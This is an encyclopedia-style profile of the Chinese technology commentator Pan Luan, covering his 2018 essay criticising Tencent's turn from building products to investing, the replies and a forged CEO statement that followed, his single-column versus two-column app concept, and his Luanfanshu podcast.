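# Pan Luan (潘乱): from Chinese internet commentator to host of the Luanfanshu (乱翻书) podcast

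## Pan Luan's early career and the industry he wrote about

Pan Luan (潘乱) is a Chinese commentator on technology companies. He became widely known in May 2018, when he published a 13,000-word essay, 腾讯没有梦想 ("Tencent Has No Dream"), on his WeChat account Luanfanshu (乱翻书, roughly "leafing through books at random"). In it, he attacked Tencent, the Shenzhen company that runs WeChat, the older messaging service QQ and a large games business. Pan argued that Tencent had turned from a maker of products into an investor. He now also hosts the Luanfanshu podcast, which covers business, technology and history.

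Before the essay, he worked in technology journalism. The South China Morning Post (SCMP), in *Has Tencent lost its creative mojo?*, identified him as a former editor at Huxiu (虎嗅), a Chinese technology news outlet. Lu and Ma (2018) called him a "veteran tech journalist" in *Has Tencent Lost Its Mojo?*, an episode of their podcast TechBuzz China, which suggests a career of some years. The China Project called him a "prominent blogger" in *A fake post purportedly from Tencent’s CEO fooled everyone, including Tencent*, but that article came out after his essay had spread, so it is weak evidence of how many readers he had before it. Neither Lu and Ma nor The China Project gave dates for his career, named other employers or said when the Luanfanshu account started.

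Pan describes himself by his writing and names no employers in his short profile in the podcast's description, which Rephonic's podcast directory entry, *乱翻书*, reproduces. He calls himself a writer of technology commentary (科技评论作者) and gives "Tencent Has No Dream" as his representative work. He also takes credit for the idea of sorting apps into single-column products, which show one full-screen item at a time, and two-column products, which show a grid of covers to pick from.

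### Self-media and its channels

The Chinese term for this kind of work is self-media (自媒体), which refers to individuals or small teams who publish on platforms under their own name, outside a news organisation. Outsiders cannot always tell whether an account is run by one person or a team. SCMP called Pan's account a "WeChat media group" (and spelled its name "Luan Fa Shu"), while other journalists referred to a single blogger.

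Like Pan, the writer known by the pen name Shou Ye (兽爷) left a newsroom for WeChat. Shou Ye had reported for the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Weekly and run the real estate section of the Shanghai outlet Jiemian before founding the WeChat account Shou Lou Chu (Fang, 2021, *Finding a Niche With Innovative Stories*). In July 2018, two months after Pan's essay, Shou Ye published "The Vaccine King" (疫苗之王), an exposé of safety violations in vaccine production at Changchun Changsheng, a major drug company in northeast China.

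Commentary attracts writers partly because it is quick to write and publish, and a writer with a WeChat account can publish without an editor. Zhang Feng, who became a newspaper editor in Chengdu in 2005 and now writes about current affairs on WeChat, told Liu (2026) about starting out with book reviews. Each review could take a month of careful reading, and Zhang then had to wait for an editor to decide when to run it. One night Zhang wrote a piece on current affairs instead, and the editor published it at nine the next morning. Zhang went on to write a weekly 2,000-character column for Tencent Dajia (腾讯大家), a publishing platform.

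A writer on WeChat opens a public account, a publishing channel inside the app, and new articles reach subscribers in the same app they use to talk to friends. Readers can forward an article to a chat or post it in Moments, a feed of what their contacts share, which The China Project likened to Facebook's News Feed. Those contacts may never have heard of the writer, but they get the article from someone they know. If enough of them share it again, it spreads far beyond the account's subscribers. Pan's essay drew more than 100,000 reads over one weekend, SCMP reported. WeChat doesn't show readers exact counts above 100,000, so the true figure may have been much higher.

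Articles also reached readers through news sites. In July 2020, the Chinese technology news site 36Kr (36氪) republished *腾讯会走向垄断吗?* ("Will Tencent become a monopoly?"; DannyData小丹尼, 2020) from a WeChat account with the author's permission. The author had asked a video's audience for questions about Tencent and built the article around the one with the most likes.

Most WeChat articles are free to read, so writers' income comes largely from advertising. Advertisers pay writers for promotional articles, and WeChat gives them a share of what it earns from the advertisements it places in their posts. Readers can also send tips. In each case, writers earn more from articles that many people forward, which is one reason self-media had a reputation for rumour by 2018. WeChat closed around 180,000 accounts for false information in 2017, according to The China Project, and Tencent was working with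 800 outside organisations to check facts.

Self-media writers worked without a newspaper's editors and lawyers, and wide circulation also brought them legal danger. In the days after Pan's essay appeared, The China Project reported that the chief executive of Yili, a state-owned dairy company, was suing two self-media bloggers for defamation. The bloggers had falsely claimed that police were investigating the executive, and Yili's share price had dropped steeply. Police took both bloggers into custody. The prosecutor cited a threshold of 5,000 reposts for defamation; one of the posts had 10,000 and the other nearly 6 million.

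Pan's position was also awkward because he was criticising Tencent on a platform it owned. Such channels can also disappear. Liu noted that Tencent Dajia, where Zhang Feng had the weekly column, shut down in 2020 after it allowed criticism of the Wuhan lockdown.

Podcasts, which Pan took up later, have a smaller audience. The most important app here is Xiaoyuzhou (小宇宙, "little universe"), where listeners subscribe to shows and the app's editors recommend episodes. Stochastic Volatility (随机波动), then the most popular podcast on Xiaoyuzhou, had about 440,000 subscribers in December 2022, according to Fang, while WeChat had passed 1 billion monthly users by the spring of 2018. Li (2025), in *对话的力量* ("The Power of Dialogue"), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, discussed the editors' picks as a form of power as well as curation, and portrayed hosts as people who work mainly out of interest.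 Xiaoyuzhou's staff supported the research and supplied data, so the portrait partly reflects their own view. In September 2025 TechNode reported that Chinese podcasting was struggling to find a paying audience.

### Tencent from copier to investor

Ma Huateng, usually called Pony Ma in English-language journalism, founded Tencent in 1998 and is its chief executive. In the early 2000s the company was already strong in messaging and games, and it had a reputation for copying everything else. When another firm found a product that people wanted, Tencent could build its own version and promote it to QQ's enormous number of daily users, so start-ups with good ideas had reason to fear its interest.

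The best-known clash, still called the 3Q war, came in 2010 with Qihoo 360, a Chinese maker of antivirus software. Rui Ma, the more experienced of the two hosts in Lu and Ma's episode, told the story from memory. Practically everyone in China with a PC had installed both 360's antivirus program and QQ, and each had hundreds of millions of users. Tencent then launched its own antivirus software. The two companies accused each other's products of being malware, and users had to remove 360 to keep using QQ. Rui Ma compared this to Apple forcing its customers to uninstall Google's Chrome browser. The information ministry eventually intervened, which Rui Ma said the Chinese government rarely does in business disputes unrelated to censorship.

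Rui Ma was unsure why Tencent had gone into antivirus software, except that someone else was succeeding at it. Tencent damaged its image by using people's dependence on QQ against a competitor, at the expense of its own users. A PC owner could replace an antivirus program in a few minutes, but anyone who gave up QQ lost touch with the people on it. Ma Huateng had to answer accusations of monopoly in the same period, and DannyData小丹尼 quoted him as calling monopoly "an annoying charge" that was sometimes only hypothetical. Ten years later, monopoly was still the subject this writer's audience most wanted to hear about.

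Tencent lost its stock market lead on 23 March 2011, when Baidu, the Chinese search company, passed it in market value for the first time. Lu and Ma put Tencent's value in that period at about $45 billion, less than a tenth of its value in May 2018. Rui Ma thinks Alibaba, the e-commerce company, was probably bigger than either, but it had not yet gone public, so it did not count in the ranking.

Tencent's managers disagreed about what to do next, and Pan's essay later described the meeting where they discussed it. Martin Lau, Tencent's president and a former Goldman Sachs investment banker, wanted to open the company to partners. Tencent would offer start-ups capital and traffic (流量), the Chinese industry's word for the flow of users that a platform can direct to its own or other companies' products. In return, Tencent would own part of businesses that it might once have copied. Many long-serving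 employees objected because they thought Tencent should grow by making new products itself.

Lau won the argument. He brought in James Mitchell, a former Goldman Sachs colleague, as chief strategy officer. Mitchell had analysed technology shares in New York and had never lived in China. Tencent then invested heavily in China and also in India, Southeast Asia and the United States. Lu and Ma told this story in their episode, but they took part of it from Pan's essay, so their version does little to confirm his.

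Ma Huateng's own words are better evidence for the change of direction, though he dated a major turn a little later. In Tencent's social responsibility report for 2013/14, he wrote that the company's overall strategy had changed greatly in those two years. He said Tencent had grown strong but wanted to sheathe its edge (收起锋芒) and return to what it did best, communication and social networking. He wanted it to be a component, an open interface for partners in many other industries. They could use Tencent's network of user accounts, social advertising and payment system, and would decide what to build. Chairmen's addresses tend to express good intentions, but this one describes much the same bargain that Lau had proposed.

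Online retail is one example of the bargain. According to Lu and Ma, by 2018 Tencent had mostly given up its own e-commerce business and relied on a stake of about 18% in the online retailer JD.com. SCMP reported that analysts saw the investment strategy as a key factor in the tenfold rise in Tencent's market value since 2011.

Tencent was still making products in these years, including WeChat, which dates from 2011. Rui Ma interviewed for a job with Tencent's investment team late that year, when WeChat had, as she remembered it, about 20 million users. The interviewers mainly asked how she would value the app and showed no interest in her views on the rest of the company. She said it was worth about $3 billion. In Lu and Ma's episode, Lu told her that by 2015 people were valuing WeChat at $100 billion. Tencent's most valuable product of the decade therefore began at almost the same time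 as its turn to investment, and any claim that investing weakened its product work has to account for that.

### The rivals of 2018

People in the industry had long called Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent "BAT". By the time of Pan's essay, Tencent's observers were worried about competition from Alibaba and a younger company, ByteDance.

Alibaba had used its money differently from Tencent. It had put billions into cloud computing and logistics and bought whole businesses, including Lazada, an online retailer in Southeast Asia. Lu and Ma pointed out that such businesses need a lot of capital and time, but their customers tend to stay. Tencent, by contrast, held a minority stake in JD.com and did not control it.

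ByteDance, under its founder Zhang Yiming, owned the news app Toutiao and the short-video app Douyin. Some people already regarded it as the biggest threat to Tencent, according to Lu and Ma. Tencent's strength was that people stayed on QQ and WeChat because their friends were there. Toutiao and Douyin use algorithms to select items for each user, so a newcomer with no contacts on the app still has something to read or watch. ByteDance was also expanding abroad, and in 2017 it bought Musical.ly, a video app that Facebook had passed up, according to an episode description for Pan's podcast on Rephonic. Tencent's own short-video products had little success, and here too it turned to a partner. The Information later reported that Tencent was close to investing $2 billion in Kuaishou, Douyin's main Chinese competitor.

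## The 2018 essay "Tencent Has No Dream" and the answers to it

Pan published "Tencent Has No Dream" on Saturday, 5 May 2018. By Monday, Tencent's president, one of its co-founders and the founder of ByteDance had all responded. Most English-language outlets reported that the essay was 13,000 words long, though Asia Times (2018) reported 10,000 and misspelled the author's name as "Pan Ran". Chinese publishers count characters, and 13,000 characters are perhaps 8,000 or 9,000 words in English.

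According to Lu and Ma, who retold the essay at length on their podcast, Pan said he had interviewed dozens of Tencent insiders. Lu and Ma named none of the insiders and hedged some of the inside stories with "apparently" and "supposedly".

### The argument

Wei Wei (2018), a reporter for Beijing Business Today, quoted Pan's central charge in *“梦想争议”下的腾讯得与失* ("Tencent's Gains and Losses in the 'Dream Dispute'"). Pan wrote that the company, then almost 20 years old, was becoming utilitarian and short-sighted, and that its strength now lay in investing. He dated the change to the end of the 3Q war, the 2010 clash with Qihoo 360. In the eight years since, he wrote, Tencent had put away its weapons and turned to investing, driven by traffic and capital.

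Those two words came from a meeting Ma Huateng held with his sixteen top managers after Baidu passed Tencent in market value in March 2011. He had each of them write down what they thought the company's core advantages were. Two answers emerged, capital and traffic, which were also what Martin Lau wanted to offer start-ups. Neither is about skill in making products, so the story supports Pan's case, but it relies on unnamed insiders and perhaps fits his case a little too well.

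However, the policy that followed is on record in Tencent's 2013/14 responsibility report, in which Ma Huateng explained the turn to partners. The report also describes a painful decision to shed Tencent's search and e-commerce businesses in 2013 and to stop relying only on businesses grown in-house. Pan and Tencent agreed that the company had made these changes but disagreed about whether they had been harmful.

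Beijing Business Today described how the policy worked. In 2014 Tencent invested nearly $8 billion in 40 companies, among them JD.com, the listings site 58.com, the restaurant-review site Dianping and the ride-hailing company Didi. It also gave its most important partners entry points inside WeChat, so users could reach their services without leaving the app. Tencent again used both money and traffic when its partners merged with competitors: Didi with Kuaidi, 58.com with Ganji, and Dianping with Meituan.

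Pan also argued that the way Tencent worked had doomed its attempts at new products from the start. He attacked the internal horse race (赛马), Tencent's practice of letting several teams build the same product and keeping the winner. Lu and Ma reported that as many as ten teams might work on one project, which Pan thought was a poor use of resources. He also said business units cooperated so badly that another Tencent department was about as hard to work with as an outside company. Lu was not fully persuaded. She said that many Chinese companies run such contests and that some investors credit the contests for the companies' success. The bureaucracy sounded to her like that of any large company.

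His other explanation was impatience. Tencent Weibo, the company's microblogging service, ran second to Sina Weibo but had more than 80 million users when headquarters gave up on it. In Pan's account, it did not make enough money, and managers with a Wall Street mentality did not want it to drag down profits. Tencent had left e-commerce in much the same way, keeping a minority stake in JD.com. Pan contrasted this with Amazon, which had invested for the long term at the expense of its profits. He also thought that Tencent had few products outside the WeChat family that kept their users. Games were hugely profitable, but the income from each one soon faded. Rui Ma pointed out that League of Legends had been popular "forever".

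Pan listed search, e-commerce, news feeds, short video and cloud computing as core areas in which Tencent had made no great product. His example for news feeds was Tiantian Kuaibao (天天快报), the first feed app that Tencent had singled out for support. It had less than a third as many daily users as ByteDance's Toutiao, even though, Pan wrote, Tencent had far more traffic, money and senior talent to put into it and owned WeChat's public accounts, the largest self-media platform in China. This is probably his strongest example, though it doesn't help the comparison with Amazon. A company that fails despite these advantages may have an organisational problem that more patience would not obviously have solved.

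### The figures and the objections

Tencent did invest heavily. Beijing Business Today cited one count of 85 deals in 2016 and 113 in 2017. Crunchbase, a database of company financing, counted 72 deals in private companies alone in 2017, the second-highest total in the world. According to the Hurun research group, Tencent had stakes in 27 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) by the end of March 2018. Only the venture capital firm Sequoia had more, with 40. Tencent and Alibaba were the only members of Hurun's top ten that were not professional investors.

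Tencent also made at least 44.1 billion yuan from its investments when ZhongAn, Sogou, China Literature and Yixin went public. On 4 May 2018, the day before Pan published his essay, Tencent's market value was HK$3.64 trillion ($463 billion), about ten times its level eight years earlier. Stock analysts had noticed the change too. In March 2018, Wen Hao and Wang Chen of the brokerage TF Securities titled their report on Tencent's results *腾讯=社交+游戏+金融+全球科技基金* ("Tencent = Social + Games + Finance + Global Technology Fund").

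None of this shows that investing had weakened Tencent's products. Google's parent, Alphabet, topped Crunchbase's table with 103 deals, so a large number of deals is not by itself a sign that a company has stopped making things. Hans Tung, a managing director of the venture capital firm GGV and an early investor in the phone maker Xiaomi, told Lu and Ma that Pan might have a point but had the causation wrong. In his view, Tencent had not produced much innovation beyond WeChat, and investment had turned out to be "a very good Plan B". Tung added that WeChat's creator, Allen Zhang, had himself come to Tencent through its acquisition of the email program Foxmail. He advised Tencent to keep buying talent, since it did not matter whether the next Allen Zhang was homegrown.

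Tung's objection weakens the essay's headline claim but not its complaints about duplicated work and poor cooperation, which do not depend on Tencent's investments in other companies.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, replied in WeChat Moments that Tencent was a larger organisation than Pan imagined and that each part of it pursued its own ideals. He wrote that reducing the company to the success or failure of one product, one strategic plan or one person's will was too narrow and ignored the work of its many product teams. Lau was not a neutral judge, since the strategy Pan criticised was largely his. He conceded that some products were not good enough, but named two, payments and online video, that had started behind and come out ahead after a long effort.

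The history of Tencent's payment business supports Lau's case. According to an article from the Chinese edition of Businessweek, carried by the news site Huanqiu in early 2019, Alibaba's Alipay had long held back Tencent's payment business. At the Spring Festival of 2014, WeChat introduced digital red packets, based on the traditional gifts of money, and Alibaba's founder Jack Ma compared the result to the attack on Pearl Harbor. So Tencent sometimes persisted with a weak product until it succeeded. According to the same article, Tencent's stake in Didi and the subsidy war that followed then helped WeChat Pay advance rapidly. Here an investment helped one of Tencent's own products, a possibility that Pan's contrast between investing and building mostly excludes.

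Zhu Xiaohu, a partner at GSR Ventures and a venture capitalist in a market where Tencent was one of the biggest buyers, defended the strategy. He told the press that it had always been the clearest of any Chinese internet company's. Tencent's core business was its social network, which produced more traffic than the company could use itself, so combining that traffic with capital was "undoubtedly" the right choice. Tencent kept the businesses built on entertainment properties and left those built on transactions, such as e-commerce, to partners. As proof that Tencent could still make products, Zhu cited two games. Honor of Kings had reached 20 million daily users in eight months, and a newer shooting game, 刺激战场, had reached 50 million in four. Pan had already granted that Tencent was good at games, so these examples don't answer his criticism of its weak areas.

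The evidence on short video was more worrying for Tencent. QuestMobile, a Chinese data company, found that short video's share of the time people spent in apps rose from 1.5% in March 2017 to 7.4% in March 2018. Messaging fell from 37% to 32.2%, and QuestMobile concluded that short video was taking share from it. But if total time in apps grew by more than about 15% over the year, people still spent more minutes on messaging than before. A brokerage report from November 2018, *腾讯的优与忧* ("Tencent's Strengths and Worries"), put the growth in time spent on Tencent's core social apps at 20% in the year to September. Its analysts thought investors were worrying too much, because ByteDance had no network of friends and contacts comparable to Tencent's.

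Even so, Tencent's managers were worried. Early in 2018 the company revived its own short-video app, Weishi (微视), although it had led an investment in Douyin's competitor Kuaishou the year before. RADII's *Tencent’s Pony Ma and ByteDance’s Zhang Yiming Become Embroiled in Spat* put the subsidies meant to draw popular video makers to Weishi at 3 billion yuan, or $478 million. Ma Huateng had recently repeated that Tencent should do very few things itself and never fight others for work they could do well. Beijing Business Today said that reviving Weishi had blurred this line.

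Zhang Yiming, whose company Pan had presented as the main threat to Tencent, sided with Tencent. He called Ma Huateng the chief executive he most admired. He wrote that perhaps things had been calm for too long, but that Tencent deliberately hid its brilliance and anyone who looked closely would find the idea of its decline unrealistic. He considered Tencent strong and still evolving in every dimension, and said others should learn from it. But the two men were not on easy terms. That same spring, according to RADII, Zhang challenged Tencent in a WeChat exchange, and Ma replied personally, calling one of Zhang's statements defamation.

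The reply of Zhang Zhidong, a co-founder of Tencent, was more telling, because he knew the company from the inside and agreed with much of the essay. He said that sharp criticism was good for Tencent. In his view, the company had too few distinctive products that changed people's lives, lost a lot of effort to internal duplication, and was not organised to suit the age of cloud computing. He called this both a problem and an opportunity. He did not criticise investing, so he did not endorse Pan's main thesis, but his points about duplication and organisation match Pan's complaints about horse races and cloud.

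Outside Tencent, the independent economist Ma Guangyuan went further than Pan and said that almost every Chinese internet company was turning into an investment firm as its main business shrank. Wu Xiaoguang, a former senior executive vice-president of Tencent, thought it would be enough for the company to do well in WeChat, games, content and payments and hold stakes in many excellent companies. Yao Jinbo, the chief executive of 58.com, in which Tencent had invested, welcomed the essay. "Concerns and scepticism will make the world better," he said, according to SCMP.

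### The forged reply from Ma Huateng

On Sunday 6 May, a screenshot of what looked like a WeChat message from Ma Huateng began to circulate. In it, "Ma" welcomed the criticism and said his dream had always been to make the best products, regardless of how much money they made. Asia Times summarised a longer version, in which "Ma" said that Tencent invested outside its core business so that other professionals could run those parts, and that he had to re-examine his team from time to time because he could not do everything himself.

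Sina Tech News, Sohu News, the news site TMTPost, the newspaper National Business Daily and Tencent's own news service all ran headlines about the message, and Tencent employees reportedly shared it on WeChat Moments. A blogger called Zen then announced on his WeChat account that he had made it with Photoshop. In remarks quoted by The China Project, he apologized to Tencent and said he was surprised that "something I wrote in a few minutes" had passed for a statement from such a large company. According to Lu and Ma, some readers thought his confession was a publicity stunt. Late that night Tencent's public relations director, Zhang Jun, confirmed that the message was fake and said he believed its author meant well.

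The forgery was convincing partly because it stayed close to Ma Huateng's known views. He had often talked about partners, most famously saying that Tencent had put "half its life" in their hands. On the Monday, Beijing Business Today still named him among the people arguing over the essay, but it quoted only his older remarks about partnership. None of these outlets carried a genuine reply from him.

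Two months earlier, however, he had defended one part of the investment strategy. At a conference in Shenzhen in March 2018, he complained that no analyst had properly understood why Tencent was buying stakes in shops and supermarkets. Huanqiu reported him as saying that the purpose was to connect WeChat's users with offline services, which would help Tencent's own payment, cloud and advertising businesses. Later, in the foreword to the company's twentieth-anniversary responsibility report, Tencent (2019), he wrote that the whole internet industry had entered a period of reflection and adjustment.

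### The reorganisation and the later record

On 30 September 2018 Tencent announced its third reorganisation. It split up its online media, mobile internet and social network business groups and created two new groups. The Platform and Content Group took in, among other things, Tencent's comics and film units, which had belonged to the games division. The Cloud and Smart Industries Group brought together cloud computing, retail, education, health care, security and location services, which Tencent had previously spread across several groups.

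The second of these changes partly met the criticism that Pan and Zhang Zhidong had made in May, but the essay did not necessarily cause it. Neither Huanqiu's long article on the new structure nor Tencent's account from April 2021 mentions Pan, and the company had other reasons to act. Its shares fell by more than 24% in 2018, and regulators had stopped licensing new games, which slowed its most profitable business. Business services were already growing. TF Securities calculated that revenue from payments and cloud rose by 120.6% in the last quarter of 2017 and made up 21.2% of the total, though the combined figure does not show how much of the growth came from cloud.

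Tencent did not change course on e-commerce. Lin Jinghua, the vice-president in charge of its work with retailers, told Businessweek's Chinese edition that the company had never planned to go back to running an e-commerce business. It would provide retailers with tools, such as WeChat Pay and advertising, and leave the selling to them. Lin did expect more of Tencent's employees to work on services for businesses. Perhaps one in ten had done so, and in future it might be three or four.

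*Tencent's AI Strategy and WAIC Product Launches*, a later newsletter by aiproem, described the horse races, Tencent's internal competitions, as still going on while high-level strategy lagged behind. At least one of Tencent's partners also copied the practice. After Tencent invested in the supermarket chain Bubugao in 2018, the chain's founder, Wang Tian, started horse races there to find the best way of selling online.

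In 2020 Tencent launched Channels (视频号), a short-video feed inside WeChat, its strongest app, where it could reach people who already used the app every day. This partly supports the brokers who had argued that the network of contacts protected Tencent. It also suggests that Pan was right to see a gap in short video, since Tencent was still looking for a product to fill it two years after the essay.

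The cloud business grew quickly and then ran into trouble. In April 2021 Tencent reported that its meeting software had become the largest independent cloud conferencing app in China and that WeCom, its version of WeChat for workplaces, served more than 5.5 million business customers. The Jiemian News reporter Cui wrote in *Tencent layoffs* (2022) that when Tencent made cuts a year later, managers started with cloud and content, which had expanded more than any other part of the company over the previous three years. A senior person at Tencent Cloud told Cui that the company had made many bad deals in its rush to gain market share, while headcount and spending rose sharply.

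Pan had wanted Tencent to spend more on risky projects and wait longer for them to make money. In these two businesses it had now done some of that, but it had not always chosen well. Cui reported that in content, Tencent had put money into unprofitable projects and rarely shut them down in time.

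## Later commentary and the founding of the podcast

Short video was one of the fields in which Pan thought Tencent had made no great product. The only idea he claims as his own in his podcast profile, as reproduced by Rephonic, also concerns short video. He describes himself there as the 单列双列产品概念提出人, the person who proposed the concept of single-column and two-column products.

### Single-column and two-column feeds

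Douyin is the usual example of a single-column app, where the user swipes from one full-screen item to the next. Xiaohongshu (小红书, also known as RedNote), an app for sharing photos, videos and advice on shopping and travel, is a good example of a two-column app, where the user taps an item's cover to open it.

Douyin starts playing a video as soon as someone opens the app. The user decides only whether to keep watching or swipe, and if they swipe, Douyin's algorithm picks the next video. Xiaohongshu shows perhaps four covers with titles, and the user scrolls past some and taps one. An algorithm picks those covers too, so the platform still does most of the choosing, but the user makes the final choice.

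The two apps therefore collect different information. In a full-screen feed, every swipe, pause, rewatch, like and skip becomes training data for the recommendation system, as Sacra's *Recommendation Feed as Product* explained in the case of TikTok, Douyin's international counterpart. A user who leaves after two seconds gives a fairly clear signal about one video, and five minutes of fifteen-second videos produce signals about twenty. In a grid, a tap shows that one cover appealed more than its neighbours, but the user may have disliked the other covers or never noticed them. The tap also comes before the user has seen the content, so the platform needs reading time, likes or saves to judge the post itself.

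The single column makes a video's opening seconds decisive for creators. Viewers don't have to recognise a name or be drawn in by a title, so an unknown creator can have a hit. Coresight Research (2020) noted that viral videos on Douyin did not necessarily come from top influencers or celebrities. But the algorithm gave popular videos even more exposure, which concentrates attention on a few of them. In a grid, creators compete with covers and titles, which favours familiar names and encourages misleading headlines but also helps specialised posts. Most people would swipe past a video about one hotel in Chengdu, but someone planning a trip there can spot it among other covers and open it.

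In a single column, an advertisement fills the screen, so everyone who reaches it sees at least the start. In a grid, it is one cover among several, and users can scroll past without really looking. Those who tap it have shown some interest, which may make each tap worth more to the advertiser. According to Sacra's *Douyin Mainstreaming and Monetization Playbook*, Douyin makes the most money when it resembles "mobile television plus shopping". ByteDance earns advertising revenue, commissions on sales and a share of the gifts that viewers send during livestreams.

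Whether an advertisement persuades people depends partly on how they are browsing, so the number of columns doesn't settle it. In *基于用户信息浏览模式的信息流广告说服策略* ("Persuasion Strategies for Feed Advertising Based on Users' Browsing Modes"), Xiao and Zhang analysed more than 1.42 million anonymised browsing records and ran two laboratory studies. Advertisements that gave information worked better on people who were browsing more of the same kind of content, and advertisements that urged action worked better on people who were looking for variety. The same person can browse either way at different times, whichever layout the app uses.

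Kuaishou, Douyin's main competitor, opened for years on a two-column grid, but comparing the two apps is a poor test of Pan's idea because they differed in much more than layout. Coresight Research reported that once a video on Kuaishou had reached a certain amount of exposure, the app moved on to promoting less-watched ones. *Kuaishou vs. Douyin* (2025), an analysis from the Rotterdam School of Management, likened this to brakes built into the ranking and judged it more sustainable than Douyin's approach. Douyin could adopt such a rule, or Kuaishou could drop it, without changing its layout.

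The apps also had different users. TechNode's *Why Kuaishou beats Douyin for e-commerce* (2020) reported that 24% of Douyin's users lived in China's largest cities, compared with 10% of Kuaishou's. The smallest cities and towns were home to 34% of Kuaishou's users and 22% of Douyin's. KrASIA's *How Kuaishou and Douyin make a business out of short videos* cited the brokerage Founder Securities, which thought that Kuaishou's users favoured strong ties with the creators they followed. Livestreamers on Kuaishou formed "families", took on apprentices and shared revenue. Kuaishou's loyal followings might come from the grid, the ranking rule or the kind of people who used the app, and comparing the two companies can't separate these causes. Changing only the layout of one app would be a fairer test.

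Pan's claim to have proposed the distinction rests on the show's own description, which gives no date. In March 2020, TechNode made a related contrast between "relationship-based" and "algorithm-driven" distribution, drawing on Huang Hai of the venture capital firm Frees Fund. Coresight Research made a similar comparison in June. Both focused on how an app decides which videos to promote and did not use the column terms. Pan's distinction is based on what is on the screen, so anyone can apply it by opening an app. He may well have been the first to use this familiar difference in layout to classify products, but analysts recognized many of its consequences without his terms.

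### ByteDance, Meta and the value of making money

The podcast's show notes sometimes contain commentary. Under the heading 乱翻书时刻 ("Luanfanshu moment"), the notes to one recent episode compare ByteDance with Meta, the owner of Facebook. They begin with ByteDance's purchase of Musical.ly, which Facebook had let go, and Meta's lavish purchase in 2025 of Manus, an AI company that ByteDance had failed to get. According to the notes, both companies are super-machines for selling advertisements in feeds, and they had been like teacher and pupil since 2012, when Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance. They were most alike in how they organised themselves and made money, and by 2018 they were openly competing around the world.

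The argument then turns to each founder's "north star metric", the one number that a company tries to raise above all others. Mark Zuckerberg and Zhang had chosen different metrics, and Douyin was extraordinarily efficient at earning money from its users. According to the notes, these two factors made it inevitable that the companies' paths would cross in 2025 or 2026, apparently meaning that ByteDance would catch up with Meta as a business. The notes also give aggressive money-making as a reason for Douyin's victory in China, where it overtook Kuaishou in early 2018 and led by 200 million monthly users by the end of that year.

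In the 2018 essay, Pan blamed managers with a Wall Street mentality for giving up on products that did not earn enough, whereas the show's notes later presented a company's desire for revenue as a reason its product won. The two positions are compatible if a company spends what it earns on improving and promoting its product, as Pan thought Amazon had done. The notes are unsigned, so someone else on the show may have written them.

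The explanation is also incomplete, because revenue can pay for promotion but users do not choose an app for its earnings. Sacra put more weight on ByteDance's decision to change Douyin's target audience. The company repositioned the app with a more neutral mix of content, then promoted it heavily and adjusted the recommendations until it reached the mainstream. Kuaishou remained large, with 300 million daily users in early 2020 to Douyin's 400 million, according to TechNode.

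### The start of the podcast

When Pan published his essay in 2018, there were only a handful of Chinese podcasts, scattered across platforms and websites. In *就是让不缺曝光的名人再次镀金* ("Just Another Layer of Gold for Celebrities Who Already Have Exposure"), China Newsweek (2026) recalled six that a listener would have known that year, four of them fairly new. By 2025 the Chinese podcast audience had passed 150 million people, according to *澎湃播客* ("The Paper's Podcasts"), an article in which Shanghai United Media Group (2026) promoted its own news site's podcasts.

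Pan started his show sometime between those dates. Rephonic's undated entry put the launch four years earlier and counted 261 episodes, published weekly. Four years of weekly episodes would come to only about 208, so either Pan often released more than one a week or the show was closer to five years old. traeai's *266.从红果到AI短剧* (2026), a machine-written summary of an episode about AI-made short dramas, numbers the episode 266 and dates it 28 April 2026. If both sources count episodes in the same way, Rephonic's figure is from somewhat before that date, and the show probably began in 2021 or 2022.

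The show's description presents it as a conversation programme about "How", "Why" and the "What" that few people have noticed. Its three main subjects are technology archaeology (科技考古), meaning the history of products and companies; observation of industries; and thinking about what comes next. It covers how star companies innovate, compete, rise and fall, and aims to give listeners information they do not already have. The essay on Tencent, with its inside history of a famous company and its warning about the future, would have fitted this description well. The description does not explain why Pan took up audio.

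### How an episode works

Pan hosts, usually with one to three guests. The show notes list the guests and their occupations, followed by a timeline of topics. Three guests joined Pan for an episode about writing: Wang Bingru, a reporter based in the United States; Banfo Xianren (半佛仙人), a finance blogger; and Sanbiao Longmenzhen (三表龙门阵), who works in self-media. They first discussed what writing still means to them when every medium is fighting for traffic, then recalled Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, and the articles that had been hits there. Many timeline entries are in the first person but do not name the speaker, so readers cannot tell, for example, whether Pan or a guest said at 3:36 that text is everything.

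Another episode was about why conversation between people had suddenly become popular again on Xiaohongshu. Pan's guests were Xu Huazhe, an assistant professor at Tsinghua University and co-founder of the company Xinghaitu (星海图), and Lan Xi (阑夕), a long-time observer of the internet industry. They discussed the idea that human conversation has historically swung like a pendulum between scarcity and surplus (2:40). A possible explanation for the trend was that people can now talk to an AI at any time, which makes a conversation with a real person more precious (4:10). All three of the show's declared subjects come up in these first five minutes.

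With a single guest, the show can come closer to an oral history. Dong Hongguang, the founder of Guangfan Technology (光帆科技), was Xiaomi's 89th employee and an early member of the team behind MIUI, the phone maker's version of Android. According to the show notes, he was one of the people who wrote the code behind the touch controls and apps that users now take for granted. He came on the show to talk about a new product, AI earphones with a camera, and about finding that he had to abandon the rules he knew. Guests like Dong know their subject from the inside but also have something to sell, so listeners have to rely on Pan to question them critically.

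### Money, audience and reception

The show's description names no sponsor or owner. Chinese podcasts generally earn money from ads read by the host, single episodes commissioned by a brand, or entire podcasts that a brand pays for as its own. In *单期50万，头部瓜分90% 预算* ("500,000 Yuan an Episode, and the Top Takes 90% of the Budget"), which Pan's former employer Huxiu republished, Douya (2026) reported that the top 1% of podcast creators took 90% of advertisers' spending and that a leading host could ask about 500,000 yuan for a commissioned episode. But advertisers struggled to measure the results, because more than 90% of listeners dropped out between hearing about a product and reaching the page where they could buy it. Most shows with advertising had one brand per episode, compared with three to five in more developed markets abroad.

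Commissioned episodes are a particular problem for a podcast about companies, because the company paying for an episode could also be its subject. A podcast about films or relationships can advertise a phone with little conflict of interest, but listeners to a technology show would need to know who had paid before they could judge how the host treated a phone maker.

China Newsweek reported that Chinese podcasting also turned towards video in 2026. Well-known television hosts started long interview shows on video platforms, and the same celebrities kept appearing as one another's guests. Yang Yi, a co-founder of the podcast company JustPod, called this a "consumption downgrade" for the content industry. Platforms that had once paid for expensive variety shows could now get a long programme and a supply of short clips for much less. The best production available cost 100,000 yuan an episode,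 excluding fees for the host and guests.

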